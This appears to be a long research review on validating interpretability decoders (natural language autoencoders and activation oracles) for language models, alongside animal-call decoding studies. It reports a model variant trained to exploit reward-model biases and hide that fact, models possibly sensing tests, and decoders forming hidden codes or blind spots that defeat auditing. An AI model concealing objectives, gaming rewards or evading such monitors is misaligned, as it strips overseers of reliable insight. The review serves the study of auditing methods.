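Researchers can check descriptions of a language model's signal more strictly, because they have the complete signal and can measure how much of it a description preserves. Both halves of an NLA, the model that writes the description and the model that rebuilds the signal from it, are trained using this measure.

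If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the average squared distance between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert this into the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

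Both models start as copies of the language model under study, but the rebuilding model keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The describing model writes nonsense if it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a *warm start* on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model is thinking. The describing model learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the rebuilding model learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

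The next stage is reinforcement learning, which no longer uses the summaries. In the version for open models, the describing model writes several descriptions of each activation. A description gets a higher reward the closer the activation rebuilt from it is to the original, and training makes the describing model more likely to write descriptions that score above the group's average. The rebuilding model trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty limits how far the describing model drifts from its earlier way of writing. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated ended with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

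The formula for L does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while FVE went up. Copying the input is another shortcut. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and train on longer texts, so an NLA cannot copy everything, but it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

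A system that only quotes the original text, without explaining anything, can achieve much of a respectable FVE. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a rebuilding model on only the last twelve tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that received activations from twelve positions.

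More training doesn't necessarily help the reader either. Bazzani and Mossing tracked whether an NLA's descriptions revealed facts such as when a book was written. On some of these tests, the descriptions improved early in training and then got worse, even as the reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may replace details useful to a person with details that help rebuild the numbers.

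They also tried rewarding true claims directly. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as the prize, and the ordinary NLA placed it at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. An NLA given the extra reward throughout training described a "likely university setting". It made fewer false claims, largely because its text contained less information. Adding the reward only briefly at the end of training worked better, cutting false claims without making the text much vaguer.

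Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is the goal of reconstruction itself. Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough to pick out the right activation, and a false description can do that. If someone asks you to find "the woman in the red coat" and only one woman is wearing a coat, you will find her even if the coat is orange.

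### Carthage, and a false start

Since an NLA begins by imitating Claude's guesses, its finished descriptions might just be those guesses reworded. One group of researchers tested this by corrupting the guesses. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with Anthropic's released code, and changed only the summaries used for the warm start.

In the first experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The describing model learned to add this to everything it wrote, but the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be harder to remove. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps, but in only 0.6% after 200.

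Training removed the slogan because it wasted space. Descriptions could be no longer than 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the rebuilding model tell one activation from another. This is reassuring about biases that apply equally to every text, but less so about biases that depend on the topic. If Claude's summaries mentioned suspicion of a test whenever the text involved blackmail, the mention would help identify activations from blackmail stories, so training could keep it.

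For the last experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were supposed to be false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the researchers had another Claude model split the NLA's descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. They called the claims that were true of the text "plausible" rather than "true", because a claim that is wrong about the text could conceivably still be right about the model's computation.

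| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites this as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself produce explanations that readers can believe as written.

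The researchers offer two possible reasons. First, a few true details may account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and the description of the workshop correctly gave "wheat" as the last word. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary summaries, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent one sort of falsehood about textiles and another about sport, the rebuilding model can learn to infer the topic from the falsehood.

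These results come from one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. The researchers say only that if the results hold at larger scale, they cast doubt on NLAs. Anthropic's larger NLA, for Claude Opus 4.6, makes true claims much more often despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so here too a higher FVE does not go with more true claims.

### Looking for hidden codes

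Under the second explanation, a falsehood is a code that carries information the rebuilding model can use but a human reader would miss. A code could also lie in a description's form, such as the order of its bullet points or an odd choice of synonym. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening descriptions to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but it also removed ordinary content. The researchers conclude that they have little evidence of hidden codes in their NLAs.

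A code in the meaning is harder to catch. Take the birds whose calls *tik* and *tok* announce left and right turns. Suppose a describing model writes "left" for every right turn and "right" for every left turn, and its partner has learned to reverse them. Every reconstruction is then perfect even though every description is wrong. Translation into French may not help, because the partner can reverse *gauche* and *droite* too.

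Denamganaï proves that this is a general limit. Let V be the describing model, R the rebuilding model and σ any consistent way of exchanging one text for another. If V's output passes through σ and R first undoes the exchange, the result is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rebuilt activation is the same even if the meanings of the words have changed, so every score based on it is the same too. Even a perfect FVE therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the description correctly. The proof shows that such codes are possible, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

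Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on stories and market scenes generated from a template, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the NLAs developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. One code used a detail that the model under study hadn't yet read, so the activation could not have contained it.

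To expose the codes, Dingeto used a rebuilding model that had never trained with the model that wrote the claims. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, which suggests that the new model was not simply worse at interpreting claims.

Full-sized NLAs seem to have a different problem. Dingeto also took a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the rebuilt activation. This is a lower limit, because the test is insensitive. In a separate check, it detected a topic known to be present only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the NLA was relying on the gist. Many of the specific facts appeared to be missing from the activation altogether. If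 so, the false details were mostly filler, which the objective never penalised because changing them made no difference to the reconstruction.

Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion by testing what a reader can learn from the descriptions. A language model wrote a short, true account of some aspect of a conversation, then up to eight false versions with one or two claims altered, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". A second language model read the NLA's description and had to pick the true account. With Qwen's NLA it scored 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%. However, it scored 56.3% with a description of some other conversation, so the wording of the accounts was giving some of the answers away. The right description closed only 12% of the remaining gap:

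(61.5 − 56.3) / (100 − 56.3) = 0.12

With descriptions from the NLA of another open model, Gemma-3-12B, the judge closed about 25% of the gap. When it read the conversation itself, it closed between 92% and 100%, partly because a judge with access to the conversation had already filtered the false accounts. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from. With Qwen's NLA, the judge scored about 86% when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations.

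Both NLAs did badly at separating true accounts from false ones. To test whether hidden codes were the reason, Denamganaï gave each NLA's rebuilding model the other's descriptions. Gemma's rebuilding model did at least as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did, so there was no sign of a private code in them. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own rebuilding model had a 12-point advantage when the true account kept its original wording, but the advantage reversed when the account was paraphrased. Hidden codes cannot be the main reason, since both NLAs did badly and only Gemma's descriptions showed any sign of a code.

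### What each check can rule out

The two checks catch different faults. Suppose researchers applied both to a decoder of animal calls, and that reconstruction meant working out from the translation which call the animal had made. Six imaginary decoders might do as follows:

| Decoder | ShufflEval | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Invents something new each time, whatever the call | About 0.5 | Fails |
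| Translates every call as "Hello" | About 0.5 | Fails |
| Recovers only a number at the start of each call | Close to 1 | Poor |
| Gives each call its own nonsense word | About 0.5 | Perfect |
| Correctly translates a repetitive exchange | About 0.5 | Good |
| Translates correctly but swaps "left" and "right" | Same as a correct translation | Same as a correct translation |

A ShufflEval score reliably above 0.5 rules out a decoder that invents each turn independently. Good reconstruction rules out one that ignores the signal, and it can also support a correct translation of a dull conversation, which ShufflEval would miss. The decoder that swaps left and right passes both checks as easily as a correct one, and only evidence from outside the text, such as a film of the birds, could reveal the error.

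A high FVE shows that the NLA's description as a whole carries a lot of information about the activation, but the sentence about a "constructed scenario" may contribute nothing. To test this, researchers could delete the sentence, rebuild the activation and see whether the error grows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with claims they could check against the input text. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to settle whether any single claim was true. Even a clear increase in error would show only that the sentence helps to distinguish this activation from others.

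## Trials in which the experimenter knows the answer

In a *known-answer trial*, researchers test a decoder on a state they have set up themselves. They might train a model to keep a particular word secret, or ask a volunteer to say a particular word silently, and see whether the decoder recovers it. They can't check a decoder this way on the blackmail transcript, because nobody knows whether Claude suspected a test. Researchers then argue that a decoder that works on planted states will also work on states nobody planted. The trial can't test that inference, which depends on how alike the two kinds of state are.

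### Secret words

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on models trained to play Taboo, a game in which the player gives hints about a word without saying it. The word never appeared in the text, so an oracle could not find it by reconstructing what was written. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The study covered three kinds of secret, and on one of them a method that used no activations beat the oracle.

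An auditor also needs to know which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. They tested four oracles, each on 20 models with different secret words. With 100 prompts per model and three questions per prompt, each method had 6,000 samples for each oracle. Without activations, an oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

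The table covers three of the five measures. In the first, the oracle writes its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it answers 20 times, and its confidence is the share of those answers that match the most common one. In the third, called *forced choice*, the researchers list the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities the oracle gives them. The last three columns show how often a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

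| Oracle | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | Written number | Agreement | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The written number was useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers. But the probabilities the oracles assigned to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", provided a useful signal for all four oracles. The oracles' activations evidently held some information about the oracles' errors that the written numbers did not convey.

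Listing the candidates helps because a wrong free answer is hardly ever another word from the list. It is usually a generic word such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the oracle's question. Suppose an oracle gives "secret", which is not on the list, a probability of 30%, the candidate "moon" 12% and every other candidate 1%. Its free answer will be "secret", but if it has to choose from the 20 candidates it will pick "moon". When an oracle's free answer was wrong, it picked the right word from the list in 32% to 48% of cases.

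An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list of candidates, and forced choice produces an answer even if none of the candidates is correct. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important one. They recommend looking for agreement between samples, which the auditor can at least use to decide which answers to check first.

Their results also show that confidence scores become much less reliable outside the cases used to tune them. A score is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers fitted a correction to the probability of the oracle's answer. When they fitted it on a random half of the samples, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the other half was about 2 percentage points. When they fitted it on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten, the gap was 13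 points. Both sets of words came from the same experiment, and a natural secret would differ from them far more.

### Oracles that learn to leave a word out

It seems sensible to train an oracle on the very model it will inspect. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. When the copies had learned only from Taboo games and gave hints willingly, the oracles named the hidden word this often:

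| Oracle trained on | Named the word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

The gaps were smaller for copies that refused to give hints, and all the oracles did worse on those copies. The blind spot was specific to the word, not the model. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

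A simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than undoing it anywhere else. The oracle probably learned to ignore "leaf" because the word influenced every activation in training but was never the answer to a question. If so, a real hidden objective that affects everything a model does could be the easiest thing for such an oracle to miss.

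### Fewer invented names

Oracles also make the opposite mistake of adding details that the activation doesn't contain. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this by splitting the job between two models. A decoder turns an activation back into text without receiving a question, and a separate language model then answers questions from that text alone. In a further stage, the decoder produces eight versions of each text, and training favors those that preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers.

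One test used 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, each giving a name, age, sex, complaint and finding. Three earlier decoders invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, while the new one did so in 10%. However, it had done so in only 6% before the preference training, so that stage can't explain the improvement. The new decoder mostly left the name out, and it gave the right name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for the others.

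Leaving out a name is better than inventing one, but the preference training also lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, which is what the question-answering model scored with no text. Accuracy on the intent behind harmful requests rose from 64% to 77%. Neither change would have shown up in a trial that counted only invented names.

### An audit with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, which is harder to find than a secret word. During training, a *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and those scores shape its behaviour. The variant had learned from made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that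 it was doing so.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use tools. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in reward models, so finding the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, while those without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions that included the phrase "known reward model biases".

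Success at that rate is useful if an auditor can make many attempts and check each lead. But the researchers had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. They placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models. Torrielli and colleagues had the same advantage when they chose the best depth for most of their oracles. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% three quarters of the way through the model and 6% halfway through.

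It is also unclear where the NLA's words came from. Its training texts did not include the Oxford documents, but it began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained what that model had learned. It might therefore mention reward-model bias because of its own weights rather than the activations it was given. That would still help the auditor, who only needs to discover that the knowledge exists, but it would be weaker evidence that the bias was active while the audited model wrote the recipe. One could test this by running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had never learned about the study.

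The benefit was also narrow. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. When auditors could search the collection of texts that included the Oxford documents, search alone worked well and an NLA added nothing. Anthropic describes the game as a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

### Claims that the text can settle

Researchers always know the text that produced an activation, so they can check any claim about that text in an NLA's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and judge each one. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the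 description of a text about Korean historical records included a real collection of such records that the text didn't mention.

Repetition is one clue to which claims are true. The researchers ran the NLA at each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. To see how much this might help, suppose true claims recur 60% of the time and false ones 20% (both figures are invented). A claim about a named person that starts with a 28% chance of being true would then rise to

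(0.28 × 0.6) / (0.28 × 0.6 + 0.72 × 0.2) = 54%

A repeated name could still be wrong nearly half the time. Neighbouring activations share most of their text, and the same describing model interprets them all, so it can make the same mistake ten times. Deleting a single claim gives only a weak clue to whether it is true, partly because false claims on the right subject help the reconstruction more than unrelated ones.

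Researchers disagree on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims barely changed. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that the standard method introduced more unsupported details as training continued. Chen's alternative rewards a description for capturing the whole range of activations that fit it, rather than for reconstructing a single activation. This limited the growth in unsupported details, and the descriptions remained as useful for predicting the model's behavior.

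All these rates are for claims about the text, and there is no comparable figure for claims about what Claude was thinking. The rate for those claims could be higher, because an activation may preserve a model's conclusions better than the wording that led to them, or lower, because the describing model can invent a motive as easily as it can invent a detail of the text, such as a white jacket.

Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing claims about the model itself. They showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions and put a black square beside the right answer to the first 30. On the last question, the square marked a wrong answer. When the model got that question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's description alone whether the square had influenced the answer.

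Here the researchers established the answer from the model's behaviour instead of planting it. The scores improved over the first 100 steps of training but not over the next 400, and better versions of the NLA did not raise them either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

Their results were more encouraging for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language, using 32 different wordings of the request. With nearly every wording, Qwen did better from an NLA's descriptions than from the text. But such a trial depends on the model judging the text poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so testing an NLA for Opus would require harder questions.

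### Silent words and invented languages

Experimenters can ask a person to say a particular word silently, although they cannot write it into the person's brain. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, two people with paralysed limbs silently said six real words and two invented ones while implanted electrodes recorded from the supramarginal gyrus, an area towards the back of the brain. A decoder running during the task identified the word 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% by chance. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied silent speech in an area that controls movement, with the aim of informing devices that restore speech.

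The first participant's 79% is strong evidence that the recordings contained information about the requested word. It is weaker evidence about spontaneous thought, because a decoder that chooses among eight words will name one of them even if the person is thinking about something else. That participant's brain activity during silent speech also partly overlapped with activity during reading and speaking aloud, so the decoder's output alone doesn't reveal which of these the person was doing. The gap between the two participants also suggests that a trial on one person is a poor guide to how well a decoder will work on another.

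Researchers cannot ask animals what they mean. The closest case in which researchers know something about the meaning is that of artificial agents that invent their own code. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to play a game in which the sender saw a photograph and sent a six-symbol message, and the receiver had to pick that photograph out of ten. The receivers succeeded 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were.

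The researchers then trained a translator on the messages and on English captions, without indicating which caption went with which message. They scored each translation by its overlap with the captions for the photograph the sender had seen. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average scores were between 6.1 and 9.2. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, and the same method scored 5.65 on captions in Chinese. The translations often included the main subject but added something that wasn't in the photograph, such as "and a mouse".

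The translations are poor, but they show that the method can recover some meaning from a code that no human designed. The comparison with untrained agents is too easy, though, because a translator that ignored the messages and wrote typical captions might also score above 0.07. A stricter test would score each translation against the captions for a different photograph.

Even in these trials, the experimenter does not fully know what the messages mean. Levy and colleagues suspect that when the receiver had to tell one giraffe from other giraffes, the agents described the camera angle or the background. A correct translation would then score badly against a caption about a giraffe. The agents were also far more like people than whales are. They shared a vision network that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, and the English captions described the same collection of photographs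 that the agents were discussing. The human languages used to test ShufflEval have the same weakness as a guide to whales, since people everywhere talk about many of the same things.

### From planted states to natural ones

A decoder's overall accuracy depends on the mixture of states it meets. Suppose an oracle is right about 90% of strong traces and 20% of faint ones. If 80% of the traces in a trial are strong, it will score

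0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%

If only 10% of natural traces are strong, the same oracle will be right 27% of the time. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the proportion of strong traces in nature, but they could not correct for a kind of state that the trial left out.

Planted states probably tend to be strong. Training a model intensively on one narrow subject can leave a trace that is unusually easy to read, which is why 90% of the training data for Karvonen's Taboo models was ordinary conversation. Planted states also tend to be simple, with a single word as the right answer, whereas a suspicion that something is a test may be vague and mixed with other thoughts. Familiarity matters too. The image decoders in NSD-Imagery had learned from people looking at pictures, and they did worse when people imagined pictures instead. Karvonen's oracles were tested on unfamiliar activations,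 because their training included none from models with planted secrets.

Every model in the trial by Torrielli and colleagues had a secret, so the trial could not measure how often an oracle reports a secret that doesn't exist. These false alarms matter a great deal when real cases are rare. For example, an oracle might flag half of all models with a hidden objective and 5% of those without one. If one model in 100 has such an objective, then out of 10,000 models the oracle will correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 495, so only 9% of its alarms will be real.

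Several changes would make it safer to generalize from planted states to natural ones. Trials should include models with nothing planted, and secrets that are missing from the auditor's list. Researchers could weaken a planted state until the decoder fails, which would show how strong a natural state has to be for the decoder to detect it. They could also plant the same state in different ways, such as by prompting one model and training another. They should choose the layer, question and alarm threshold using one kind of secret, then test them unchanged on another.

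It also helps if the people searching don't know what the others have planted. The researchers who first built a model that exploits reward-model biases gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its objective, and three teams identified the objective. In a test of a silent-speech decoder, a volunteer could choose a word and reveal it only after the decoder had produced its output.

Researchers could run a separate known-answer trial for the NLA's sentence about a "constructed scenario." They could train a copy of Claude on documents stating that a certain surname appears only in safety tests, then give it realistic stories with and without that surname. If the NLA's output mentioned a test only when the surname appeared, clumsy writing in the stories could not be the explanation. It would be better to use an NLA trained on the original Claude, because one copied from the altered model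 would already contain the rule about the surname in its weights.

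## Playing calls back and editing activations

Researchers can test a reading by giving the subject the matching signal and checking whether the subject behaves as the reading predicts, instead of planting a state and checking whether a decoder recovers it. With animals, they use *playback*, which means playing recorded or synthetic calls and measuring the response. With language models, they usually use *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations.

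These experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit a recording equally well. Suppose whales dive 60% of the time in the five minutes after a certain coda, and 20% of the time in the five minutes after any other moment (both figures are invented). A decoder can use the coda to predict dives whether the coda prompts them or hunger leads the whales to both call and dive. Playing the coda through a loudspeaker at random moments removes the link with hunger. If the whales still dive 60% of the time, the coda prompts dives, but if they dive only 20% of the time, the coda was just a by-product of hunger.

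### Monkeys, elephants and dolphins

The classic playback study is *Monkey Responses to Three Different Alarm Calls* (1980), by Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler. They recorded the alarm calls that vervet monkeys in Kenya gave to leopards, eagles and snakes, then played them from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was around. The monkeys tended to run into the trees for the leopard call, look up for the eagle call and look down for the snake call. Changing a call's length or loudness made little difference to how they responded.

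General fright can't explain this, because it would change how strongly the monkeys react, not where they look. A monkey can choose the right escape from the sound alone. But the monkeys would behave the same way whether the call meant "snake!" or "look down!", so the experiment can't show whether it names a predator or gives an instruction. Sanders, in an article for UC Berkeley, reports that biologists don't know whether the monkeys picture a snake.

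In *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (2024), Michael Pardo and colleagues first used a classifier to identify which elephant a caller was addressing. Across 469 rumbles by 101 callers, it was right 27.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for a null model, which showed that the calls contained information about the addressee. To test whether elephants use that information, the team played 17 elephants two rumbles by the same caller, one originally addressed to the listener and one to another elephant. The listeners reacted more strongly to the rumbles addressed to them. This suggests that some calls work rather like a name, as Mo (2026) puts it in *Una IA le habló a un pájaro. El pájaro le contestó*.

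Using the same caller for both rumbles ruled out the possibility that the elephants simply preferred a familiar voice. But a mother may rumble more softly to her youngest calf than to her sister, and the calf could recognise the softness rather than a name. One way to settle this would be to cut the supposed name out of one rumble and splice it into another, but the team could not tell which part of a rumble carried it.

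With dolphins, researchers have isolated the feature they were testing. Each bottlenose dolphin has a *signature whistle* with its own pattern of rising and falling pitch. In *Signature whistle shape conveys identity information to bottlenose dolphins* (2006), Vincent Janik, Laela Sayigh and Randall Wells synthesised whistles with this pattern but without the caller's voice. Nine of the 14 dolphins turned towards the loudspeaker more often for a relative's whistle than for a familiar, unrelated dolphin's. The pattern therefore seems to be enough for a dolphin to recognise who is whistling.

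A head turn is less informative than the vervets' three escapes, since it shows only that the dolphin found one sound more interesting. Sayigh's more recent work, on whistles that many dolphins share, faces the same problem. Her team suggests that one of these whistles works as an alarm and another as a query about something unexpected. Dolphins that swim away from the supposed alarm would fit that reading, but they might also swim away from any strange noise. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison with an equally unfamiliar whistle that has no supposed connection with danger.

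### A loudspeaker that answers

Ordinary playback is a poor imitation of a conversation because the loudspeaker does not respond to the animal. *Leveraging AI-powered interactive playbacks to decipher rules of communication in zebra finches* (James, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that generates finch calls in real time, adjusting their timing and sound to the live bird's calls. The Earth Species Project, which took part in the work, calls the model ZF-AIM.

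The team first analysed over 1,000 hours of exchanges between female finches, with more than 1.5 million calls. The females were selective about which calls they answered, and they rapidly changed the sound of their own calls during an exchange. Their behaviour reproduced key features of these natural exchanges when they exchanged calls with ZF-AIM, but not when they heard fixed recordings. In an earlier version of the study, the team made the weaker claim that fixed recordings reduced some aspects of the interaction.

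James and colleagues then disabled parts of the model. Some aspects of the exchange were impaired when the model could still reply to the bird but could no longer vary the sound of its calls. The team concluded that timing and sound contribute to the exchange in different ways. Natural recordings could hardly have shown this, since a live finch varies both at once.

The experiment supports claims about how finches take turns, but not about what they are telling each other. ZF-AIM's success at holding a finch's attention isn't evidence that it has learned what any call means, because people would probably keep talking to a machine that had learned to say "mm" and "really?" at the right moments, even if it didn't understand their language.

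### What trained finches confuse

Playback is slow because each call normally needs its own experimental design and predicted response. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* reports that after 65 years of study, researchers have used playbacks to test the meaning of fewer than half of the chimpanzee's call types and only one combination of calls. Many calls also have no obvious response. For example, a contact call may only get another contact call in reply.

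Zebra finches have about 11 types of call, which biologists had sorted by sound and by what the birds were doing. In *Categorical and semantic perception of the meaning of call types*, Julie Elie of UC Berkeley, de Witasse-Thezy and colleagues (2025) tested the whole repertoire with one method. They trained finches to listen for one type at a time. According to Sanders, a bird heard several hundred calls in random order, drawn from about 8,000 calls by more than 30 birds. One type earned seeds, and the bird could peck a button to skip any other call, so its pecks showed which calls it took for the rewarded type.

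The finches could tell all the call types apart, even in calls from many different birds. They sometimes confused the "tet", a soft call between finches that are close together, with the distance call, a loud honk or whistle between finches that can't see each other. These two calls sound very different, but both keep birds in touch. The finches seldom confused the tet with the "thuk" alarm call, which sounds much like it.

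Birds will inevitably confuse some calls that sound similar, so the researchers had to estimate how much confusion to expect. According to Earth.com's *Zebra finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence*, they compared two maps of the repertoire, one made by a classifier from the sounds and one based on the birds' choices. Calls with a shared use were closer together on the birds' map than their sounds would predict. The conclusion depends partly on the classifier. If tets and distance calls share some acoustic quality that finches hear and the classifier misses, birds that mixed them up because of their sound would seem to have done so because of their meaning.

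Elie argues that the birds must have a mental representation of meaning, because otherwise they would have no reason to mix up calls with similar uses. The evidence that they group calls by use is good. Her colleague Frédéric Theunissen goes further and says, with the qualification "indirectly", that they understand the calls. But finches may hear tets and distance calls from the same companions on similar days, and so link the two sounds without representing what either is for.

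The method also can't determine what a group of calls means. If two calls swapped meanings and nothing else about the repertoire changed, the map of confusions would look the same, just as the birds' *tik* and *tok* fitted both directions. The observers who noted what the finches were doing supplied the word "contact".

The finches' mistakes are still useful to someone building a decoder because finches are the calls' intended listeners. The toddler study by Taub's team suggested that a network can group sounds in ways that don't match the situations behind them. Researchers could give a network the same finch calls and compare its errors with the birds'. If it confused tets with alarms but never with distance calls, it would be sorting the calls by sound rather than by use, as the finches do.

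### From rabbit to mouse, and from reward to penalty

An NLA makes it easy to edit a language model's activations, because half of it already turns text into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test an interpretation of Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model the first line of the carrot couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote more, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers took this to mean the model was already planning its rhyme.

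They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The rebuilding model turned both the original and the edited text into activations, and the difference between these, Δ, gave the direction in which to push. If h is the model's real activation at the end of the line, steering replaces it with

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

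At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". In one example it wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Overall, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a success rate of about half. "Mouse" and "house" were the most common endings, but some lines were partly incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also tried replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5 when they did it at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. They suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation may not be accurate enough.

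Another experiment used the request for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one because of the reward formula in its instructions. It never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and averaged the resulting vectors. They added the average at only that token and sampled an answer, then repeated the process ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

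The random vector controls for disruption. A large enough change to the activations in any direction might disrupt the model's tendency to give even numbers, so the edited description has to work better than a comparable random change.

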